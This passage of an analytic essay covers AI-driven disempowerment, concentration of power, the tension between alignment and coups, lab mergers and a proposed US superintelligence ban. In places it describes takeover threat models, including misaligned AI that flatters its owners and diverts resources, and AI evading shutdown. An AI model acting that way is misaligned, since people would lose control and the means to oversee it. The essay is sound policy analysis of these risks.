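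Another commenter replied that a human ruler would ask a superintelligence how to make their power permanent. The first reader granted that the superintelligence might offer immortality, or company that replaced human relationships. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power isn't enough to show that disempowerment would be permanent. One also has to explain why attempts to correct it would fail, for example because the economy and the armed forces were completely automated.

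*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses Chile's 1973 coup as an example of a sudden takeover that was hard to prevent and to reverse. The dictatorship reportedly tortured tens of thousands of people and killed thousands, but it ended after 17 years. A regime with a 2 percent chance of falling each year has a 64 percent chance of falling within 50 years. If obedient AI lowered the yearly chance to 0.1 percent, the chance within 50 years would be 5 percent, and the regime would last 1,000 years on average.

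For someone who cares mainly about the next million years, a thousand-year tyranny would be far better than extinction, unless the ruler used that time to permanently decide the fate of the rest of the universe. But the chance that the tyranny would end centuries later is worth very little to people who would live and die under it.

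## How unequal gains can lead to loss of power for everyone

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without a dictator or anyone else planning it, because companies, governments and individuals keep choosing AI over people when it is cheaper or better. If so, how people divide the gains from AI could help cause a catastrophe, so they can't put off the question until the danger has passed.

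### Why institutions serve people

The argument starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but that nothing guarantees this. People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and unintentionally because the institutions depend on their labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think that the unintentional influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because every society so far has had it.

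In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. A café sells coffee because customers want it and can pay, and most of them can pay because an employer needs their work. If AI does that work instead, the money will go to whoever owns the AI. Unless someone redistributes it, companies will have less reason to make what former workers want.

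People might stay well off while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford basic necessities, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. People could prosper for years without noticing that real hardship was coming. In one simplified model in their paper, wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete.

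Governments also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This need has given rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights, but AI could end that need. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to carry them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear. Duvenaud gives the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect that, as he tells it, rejected violence and sex. AI systems that create ideas and pass them to one another could keep an ideology going even if it was terrible for people.

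People might still make more art than ever. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with North America, where many Indigenous artists are flourishing with modern tools but their cultures have little influence on the states around them.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson accepts the point about ideas but expects people with money to keep choosing what they read and watch. If AI-made entertainment visibly harmed some of them, others would copy the people who were doing better. That would help only if people kept their money, so the cultural argument depends a good deal on the economic one.

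### How one loss leads to another

Using one institution to repair another could still leave people without power. If companies stop paying wages, the government could tax them and pay everyone an income. This would keep people fed but leave them dependent on a government that no longer needed them. If the government also regulated AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, it would gain power over what voters believed. Giving voters more direct control of the government would help only as long as nobody was manipulating them.

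Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profits on keeping the practice legal and popular. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which spent money for decades to influence laws and attitudes to smoking.

People can lose power even if every AI follows its instructions. Suppose a company tells its AI to cut costs, and the AI does so by replacing most of the staff. The company's competitors then have to do the same or lose customers. Workers become powerless, though no one told any of the AIs to make that happen. Duvenaud makes a similar point about clickbait. Viewers regret watching it and producers know it is poor, but a producer who makes something better gets fewer views. Giving every producer an obedient AI wouldn't change which content gets more views.

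Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested a small version of this problem. They simulated a grid containing a user, a bystander and an AI assistant that could move boxes out of the way, or into it. They measured each person's influence by how much information that person's actions gave about where things would end up:

E = I(actions; future state)

E is zero if the bystander ends up in the same place whatever they do. Yang and colleagues trained the assistant to increase the user's E and ignore the bystander's. They compared the bystander's influence with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. The trained assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27 to 96 percent of the randomly generated grids, depending on the conditions.

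They also proved a condition under which this must happen. Suppose the assistant chooses actions that help the user but reduce the bystander's influence by at least δ each, and it chooses them more often than the reference assistant does, by a total of η. If everything else it does increases the bystander's influence by at most ε, the bystander loses influence overall whenever ηδ > ε. The proof is close to simple arithmetic, but it confirms that the harm requires neither malice nor disobedience.

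Harm varied greatly with the assistant's goal, even on identical grids, and more capable assistants didn't always cause more harm. A better choice of goal could therefore prevent some of it. The experiment shows how obedient AI can take influence from people it isn't serving, but it provides little evidence about whether a society would let this continue, because the simulated bystanders couldn't complain, bargain or vote.

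### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a future AI economy with rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from oil or another resource. A government that relies on taxes has a financial reason to educate people and help them earn more, but one that relies on oil needs only enough workers, roads and ports to extract it. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to lose their reason to invest in people in the same way, which they call the intelligence curse.

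The Democratic Republic of the Congo has an estimated $24 trillion worth of minerals in the ground, yet almost three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Norway's oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each citizen. According to Drago and Laine, oil provides about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue, and mining provides about a third of the Congolese government's. Since these shares are so similar, dependence on resources can't explain the difference between the two countries.

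Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison. Each was desperately poor around 1970, then had one autocrat in power for decades, and received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor. Drago and Laine take these figures from the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who argue that rulers share oil money when they face a credible threat of revolt.

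A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* correctly objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions prevent the curse. Some writers draw stronger conclusions from such comparisons than the evidence supports. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI, includes Saudi Arabia and Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths. The comparison does show that a government with enough resource income can neglect its people, but not that most such governments will.

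Still, the cases that went well are not very reassuring about AI. Oman's rulers had to fear a revolt, and AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could make revolts much harder. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, long before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a study that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. If AI has a similar effect, people need to decide how to share the income before most of it arrives. *Position* recommends that governments pass its tax early for this reason, while they still have an incentive to look after people.

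The resource curse could be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy, and oil states still need human soldiers and officials. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) raises a similar concern from economics, but treats the collapse of democratic institutions as an unlikely extreme and says AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

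### Workers, voters and small owners

A hypothetical country illustrates how people might lose power, one group after another. It produces 100 units of output a year, of which workers earn 60 and owners receive 40 as profit. The government taxes wages and profits at 30 percent. AI then raises output tenfold and does nearly all the work.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 |
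| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Profits | 40 | 970 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 9 |
| Tax from profits | 12 | 291 |
| Share of tax that comes from wages | 60% | 3% |

Workers lose first, as their combined pay after tax halves from 42 to 21 and they lose most of the leverage they had from striking. Before AI, a general strike would have stopped almost all production. Now production would continue without them, and a strike would cost the government at most 3 percent of its revenue. But the country is far richer. If the government spent 100 of its 300 units of revenue on payments to former workers, they would have 121 between them, nearly three times what they had before.

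Real economies have not clearly reached this stage. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether job losses from AI show up in economy-wide figures yet. In the model in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), wages can rise even while labour's share of income falls, but the paper warns of political dangers if workers don't own a significant part of the capital. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. Some workers would then gain for a while at the expense of others, which might make it harder for workers to act together.

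In the invented country, everyone can still vote, and the payments make former workers better off than ever. But although a government that cut the payments would lose votes, it would lose hardly any revenue. It might also feel pressure to cut them, because a rival country that spent the money on more AI could pull ahead. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that people with no other income might become full-time activists for larger payments. Governments would then have a reason to limit citizens' power, and automated police would make that easier.

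Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks scenarios like this one include the ways each loss speeds up the others but none of the ways people slow things down, such as protests, political movements and refusal to use the technology. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, likewise points out that people will keep the power to vote and regulate AI, and that governments can make payments to those who lose their jobs.

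Jedlička is surely right that people would resist, but they would have the most leverage while employers still needed them and most government revenue still came from their wages. A movement that won a share of AI profits then might also protect voters and small owners. If it waited until the payments were under threat, its members could still march, but a strike would cost employers and the government almost nothing.

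Small owners may also become unable to afford necessities, even though their income doesn't depend on an employer or the government. Suppose a retired teacher's savings bring in $40,000 a year, of which $10,000 goes on rent and energy. If the savings are in a fund that grows with the AI economy, the teacher does very well. If they are in older companies, the income might grow by 5 percent a year while AI businesses push up the price of land and energy by 20 percent a year. Rent and energy would then take the entire income within eleven years.

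It matters a great deal who can buy shares in AI companies. Duvenaud noted that several leading ones were still private, so larger investors could invest in them directly but ordinary people could not. In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author imagines monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city. Some have better access than others to human representatives who sincerely argue for their interests. The city keeps bidding for the land and taxing it until even "the monkeys with index funds" have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent.

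Davidson suggests using taxes on AI to give everyone some capital, with a law requiring them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have their own income and wouldn't need the government to renew a payment every year. A later government could repeal the law or tax the savings away, so voters would still have to defend the scheme, but they would have more money to do so. It would have to start while voters still had enough influence to get it passed, and workers about to lose their jobs would have the most to gain.

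The groups could lose power in a different order. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots become legal persons with their own incomes. Humans become a minority of consumers, and only the few who own robots still matter economically. Humans then become a minority of voters too.

### Would the largest owners lose power too?

At this point, the heads of AI companies, their biggest shareholders and a few officials have gained from everyone else's losses. Rule by a few is already a catastrophe for the people left out, but Kulveit and colleagues go further and claim that humanity as a whole could lose control.

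Most objections in the LessWrong discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues concern this last step. Ryan Greenblatt doubts that it would happen if developers could align AI with the people it serves at little extra cost. Powerful people want to keep their power, so if they had honest, capable AI advisers, they could ask whether a new way of running a company or government would make them lose control, and refuse it if it would.

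Another commenter asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power if companies kept working for them. The commenter also asked what would stop a politician from winning votes by pointing out that people were starving while the country built gold statues for AI gods, and wanted a simple story in which every step was plausible and AI ended up in charge, rather than a dictator or a group of shareholders. Davidson adds that only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so perhaps a few dozen people would have to agree to stop.

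The co-author who wrote about the monkeys replies that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to solve problems that require everyone to act together. If several states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate peace. Or they might compete to make threats that nobody could take back, and the weaker states might refuse any deal too complicated for them to trust. The co-author isn't sure which is more likely, and says the disagreement depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together; nobody has good evidence on that yet.

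Good advice also helps only if the recipient wants it. A commenter pointed out that Hugo Chávez, as president of Venezuela, could have asked the world's best economists about price controls, and they would have advised against them. Advisers would also need to recognise the danger, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that researchers still lack a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone.

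Competition might force owners to give up control even if they saw the problem. Suppose two companies start at equal size. One lets AI make every decision and grows by 50 percent a year. The other has people review the important decisions and grows by 40 percent. The careful company would have 33 percent of their combined size after 10 years and 11 percent after 30. But if keeping control only shrank it by a tenth at the start, and it then grew as fast as its rival, it would keep 47 percent indefinitely.

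So much depends on whether human control has a continuing cost. If AI is reliably obedient, control probably doesn't need to have one, because an owner can let AI run the whole business and keep only the right to the profits and the power to change the AI's instructions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people routinely delegate decisions like this, and that depending on someone else's work doesn't by itself mean losing power. A continuing cost is much more plausible if alignment is imperfect and owners have to keep checking for mistakes.

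The historical evidence for this is weaker than pessimists suggest. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, although they began with most of the wealth and political connections. The example shows that owning the old sources of wealth isn't enough to keep power when the economy changes quickly. But the entrepreneurs were also human, so it doesn't show humans as a whole losing power. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine expects labour-replacing AI to make existing powers more entrenched, which is closer to permanent rule by a few than to everyone losing power.

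For power to pass from human owners to AI, AI systems would probably need to own things, or to make so many decisions for their owners that ownership became a formality. One co-author replied on LessWrong that he expected limits on AI rights to be the first safeguard to fail. Duvenaud thinks it would be hard to deny legal standing forever to the most productive and charismatic beings in society. He admits he has no "slam-dunk story" in which humans fail to keep even a small share of the income. Davidson points out that governments could tax AI incomes heavily, and that AI systems competing with endless copies of themselves might earn very little anyway.

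Davidson has also tried to make the strongest case for the last step. In his version, AI is somewhat misaligned but isn't trying to seize power. Owners have to use it to compete, and it gives them a little of what they want while diverting more than 99 percent of resources to worthless projects of its own. AI that flatters people sells better than AI that tells them the truth, so owners come to believe that nothing is wrong, or that AI deserves the resources more than they do. He finds this coherent but not very likely. He guesses that if alignment works, everyone losing power is ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

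That seems a fair judgement of the last step, though it is one person's guess. The argument for the earlier losses is much stronger, because it assumes only competition, obedient AI and owners who don't share enough. The advisers who might save the owners could also be less helpful to everyone else. Duvenaud expects governments to keep the best AI for themselves and give the public only versions that won't help people organise an effective protest.

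If the largest owners were in danger after all, they might notice too late. They would have gained from each earlier stage and had little reason to stop it. By the time they wanted to slow down, they would need other people's help to make rival companies and countries slow down too, but those people could no longer help by striking, voting or using their savings.

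## Whether work on one danger helps or hinders work on the other

Someone could accept the points above about rulers, races and unequal gains and still insist that people deal with misaligned AI first. The order matters only if the two efforts compete for attention and money, or if progress on one undoes progress on the other.

### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

The people who complain most about competition worry about present harms, and they think talk of extinction is crowding those harms out. *The AI Con*, a 2025 book by the computational linguist Bender and the sociologist Hanna, treats existential risk as a scam and AI as elaborate autocomplete. In an earlier article for Scientific American, they listed harms that AI already enables, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by software that manages workers, and discrimination in housing and health care.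 An editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

The charge returned in September 2026, when Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for slower AI development. Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), in The Intercept, called such talk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Lennard found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) adds a financial motive, since a machine that could end the world sounds worth a huge investment. However, Lennard mentions that AI stocks had recently fallen amid the warnings, which weakens the case that they work as a sales pitch.

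A day after publishing that essay, the magazine ran a reply by Leigh Phillips, whose Jacobin article also described the Hugging Face break-in. Phillips discusses "criti-hype", a term the scholar Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. He grants that there has been plenty of hype, but argues that a danger can be real even if earlier warnings were exaggerated. Many of the people asking for precautions are independent academics, regulators and whistleblowers. One is Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, although he was warning about banking systems, not extinction.

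Phillips wants unions and regulators to confront the dangers together. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) likewise argues that managing existential risks will mean taking on the AI industry's concentrated power. On this view, fighting over who controls AI is one way to prevent a catastrophe.

### What the experiments found

Experiments can partly answer whether extinction warnings distract people from AI's present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in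 the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers.

The extinction headlines did what one would expect to people's views on extinction. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen:

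| Question about present harms | Change in an earlier experiment | Change in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of causing them? (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely are they within ten years? (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How significant would their impact be? (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests. After this adjustment, the rise of 0.18 is the only clear effect in the table. The fall of 0.42 is the best evidence for distraction, but it only just misses the usual standard of significance, with an adjusted P value of 0.051. The third experiment, which was the largest with 4,800 people, didn't reproduce the fall, although it would make sense if people who had just read about extinction thought biased software mattered less.

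These ratings come from members of the public who had read a few headlines. Participants could rate both dangers highly, but legislatures have limited time for hearings and foundations have limited money to divide between the two. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

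The evidence on legislators consists only of scattered examples. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. The paper also cites a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that donors were still supporting AI ethics organisations as concern about extinction grew.

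None of this shows what politicians and donors would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Uuk also works at the Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 letter called for a six-month pause in AI development, so he isn't a neutral party. Still, the paper concedes some trade-offs. Someone worried about present harms might want developers to remove bias and toxic language from training data, which might do little to prevent an AI takeover.

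The mootness claim needs evidence that arguments about who benefits draw attention away from misalignment. Hoes and Gilardi's distraction hypothesis concerns the reverse effect. Senator Bernie Sanders's record is slight evidence against the kind of distraction the mootness claim needs. In June 2026 he introduced a bill to give the federal government half the stock of the largest AI companies. According to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026), he valued the resulting fund at $7 trillion and said it could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. Within three months he was also proposing to ban superintelligence.

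### Obedient AI works for whoever gives the orders

The two efforts could also conflict even if both had unlimited money, because a method that made AI reliably follow its operator's instructions would work for a would-be dictator too. It would also make AI easier to sell, so companies would build more of it sooner.

Nielsen develops the second point in *ASI existential risk* (2025). His main example is training on human feedback, which made ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots. ChatGPT became one of the fastest-spreading consumer products in history, and its success helped start a race to superintelligence. Nielsen calls alignment "market-supplied safety" because companies will pay for whatever makes their products acceptable to customers and governments. He thinks they will not pay nearly enough to stop dangerous technologies from spreading.

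Nielsen worries most about the power that AI gives people, whether or not AI ever escapes control. Suppose a superintelligence could design a cheap virus that could kill most of humanity. The AI's makers might train it to refuse such requests, but others could use the same training methods to build a version that complied. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Nielsen argues that in such a world, controlling AI wouldn't be enough to keep people safe.

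Nielsen thinks one additional person should usually work on governance, on slowing AI down, or on defences outside the companies, though he doesn't conclude that all alignment research is a mistake. He admits that he can't see a complete plan, and that outsiders will increasingly depend on the companies' AI to do this work. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes objected that if a single superintelligence is going to dominate the world, alignment is the goal. Nielsen replied that it would still be only part of making the world safe, and that the market would supply plenty of it anyway.

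Alignment researchers can answer that the alternative is worse. If at least one company will build powerful AI as fast as it can, then without alignment the power goes to the AI itself. For a rough comparison, suppose alignment research cuts the chance of misaligned catastrophe from 50 to 40 percent. If nonplus is right that rule by fewer than 25 people has a 23 percent chance when alignment works, the overall chance of such rule rises from 11.5 to 13.8 percent, because AI is more likely to obey somebody. But the chance of one disaster or the other falls from 61.5 to 53.8 percent.

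To cancel that benefit, the research would also have to raise the 23 percent to about 36, assuming the two disasters are equally bad. If the research erased half of the ten-point gain by hastening AI, raising the figure to 30 percent would be enough. Either increase would be a large effect for alignment research, so the reply seems right about such research as a whole. But it doesn't fully answer Nielsen. The calculation counts the future in his virus example as safe, because nobody has lost control of AI and no small group rules.

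Some kinds of alignment research are also much more useful to a dictator than others. Experiments showing that models deceive their operators would not help someone plotting a coup, and might deter them. Tools for finding hidden goals help against both dangers, because inspectors could use them to find a misaligned model or one with a secret loyalty to its maker. A technique that made a model obey every order from whoever held the password would be ideal for a coup.

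Developers could instead train models to follow ordinary instructions but refuse to help anyone seize power. But a model that is allowed to refuse is harder to correct when its judgement is wrong. It might, for example, mistake a lawful change of management for a coup. Developers could partly solve this by allowing the model to refuse tasks but training it never to resist being switched off or retrained. Plotters could then retrain it to obey them, so someone outside the company would have to monitor who retrains it.

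### One project or several

Merging AI projects would reduce the pressure to race, but it would also concentrate power. In Gan's model of racing labs, going from three labs to two lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent. A single lab would have no rivals and would bear all the danger it created, so it should move about as slowly as three labs bound by a common rule, with a risk of around 6 percent.

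The earlier formula, V = (1 − p) × D, shows how much worse the surviving future can be before merging the labs does more harm than good. When the race carries a 75 percent risk, merging is worthwhile unless it makes the surviving future less than about 27 percent as good as it would have been. If the race carries a 25 percent risk and a merged lab would reduce this to about 4 percent, the threshold rises to 78 percent. People who think AI is extremely dangerous can therefore accept much more concentration of power than people who think it is only fairly dangerous.

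But a rule that binds all the labs gives the same reduction in risk without putting one organization in control of all advanced AI. The best reason to merge the labs anyway is that the rule might be impossible to enforce. Each of three labs could secretly break it to get ahead of the others, an incentive a single lab wouldn't have.

A merger of Western companies would still leave them competing with China. In Armstrong's model, with μ, the maximum capability, at 0.5 and everyone's enmity at 0.6, five Western companies and one Chinese company run an 88 percent risk of disaster. Merging the five Western companies lowers it to 72 percent. However, a single project with American military involvement might alarm Beijing far more than five companies selling chatbots. If the merger raised enmity to 1, the risk would be 83 percent and most of the benefit would be gone. But a project that pooled five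 companies' computers and staff might also get a larger lead than the model assumes, and could use it to be careful.

In 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought examined whether the West should have a single AGI project. They weren't sure whether this would reduce racing overall or better protect AI models from theft, but they expected it to concentrate power. They tentatively concluded that a single project would probably do more harm than good, and that people should work on making AGI development safer whether there is one project or several.

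Their concern about power seems justified, because a merger removes several checks. Staff who saw something alarming couldn't leave for a competitor and warn it. Officials who doubted the project's advice couldn't ask another company's model. If the government ran the project, it could no longer act as an outside check. Sharing command among several governments would restore some of this protection, provided none of them could give the AI orders alone.

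### A ban aimed at both dangers

A ban on superintelligence would avoid the choice between one project and several. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it later that month. They presented it as a response to both dangers. In his office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders warns that companies are losing control of their technology and objects to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs".

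*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first sets a low bar, covering AI that matches or exceeds human mental abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. This second definition applies no matter who gives the orders, so a model built for a coup would be illegal even if it was perfectly aligned with the plotters.

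The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The department would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence that was built. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would seek agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

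*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. Two politicians who campaign against oligarchs had therefore gained the support of people who mainly fear AI itself.

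That alliance makes sense, because a ban that worked would reduce both dangers. Suppose that people will otherwise build superintelligence for certain, that the ban halves this chance, and that nonplus's 23 percent is right:

| Chance of misaligned catastrophe without a ban | Chance of rule by a few without a ban | Reduction in the combined chance | Share of the reduction due to rule by a few |
|---|---|---|---|
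| 5% | 21.9% | 13.4 points | 81% |
| 50% | 11.5% | 30.8 points | 19% |
| 90% | 2.3% | 46.2 points | 2% |

Someone who doubts that AI will turn against its makers can therefore have good reason to support the same law as someone who is sure it will. The halving is invented, and the table leaves out what people would lose if they never had a superintelligence that worked well. For Bostrom's dying patient, that loss could outweigh everything else.

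Critics object that the bill covers far more than superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that it also bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, and the first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate research, so the ban would apparently cover AI already in use.

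Some supporters may want that. But if every leading company is breaking the law, officials can choose which ones to prosecute. This leads to a more serious objection, which is that enforcing the ban requires a strong state, and most of nonplus's 23 percent comes from routes that involve a head of government. The new department would have access to the country's most capable models. Advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, so a president could reward friendly companies and delay the rest. The bill provides for a board of independent experts, but only to advise.

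A government could also forbid everyone else from building superintelligence while secretly building its own. The sponsors' summary applies the ban to any "person or entity" and mentions no exemption for the armed forces. But outsiders would still find a secret military project hard to detect if the only inspectors worked for the same president as the military.

These are good reasons to change the bill, but probably not to reject the idea of a ban. By the table's figures, for someone who puts the chance of misaligned catastrophe at 50 percent, enforcement would have to add about 31 percentage points to the chance of rule by a few to cancel the ban's benefit. For someone who puts it at 5 percent, enforcement would have to add about 13 points. A department that destroys dangerous models is unlikely to add that much, because the president would have no such models to command, but one that keeps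 them for study might. Congress could reduce the danger by naming the armed forces in the ban, letting courts review refusals of approval, and giving inspectors from outside the executive branch the same access as the department's own.

The bill was unlikely to pass the Congress of September 2026. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He thinks it might attract some Republicans. The day before he first called for that ban, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

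A narrow ban could also reduce both dangers. Developers would have more time to examine each model before the next one arrived, and a company with a small lead would have a harder time making it decisive. Inspectors would still need access to the labs to find out how much of the research AI was doing. Congress would also have to decide how much is too much, and the existing bill is little help because it uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it.
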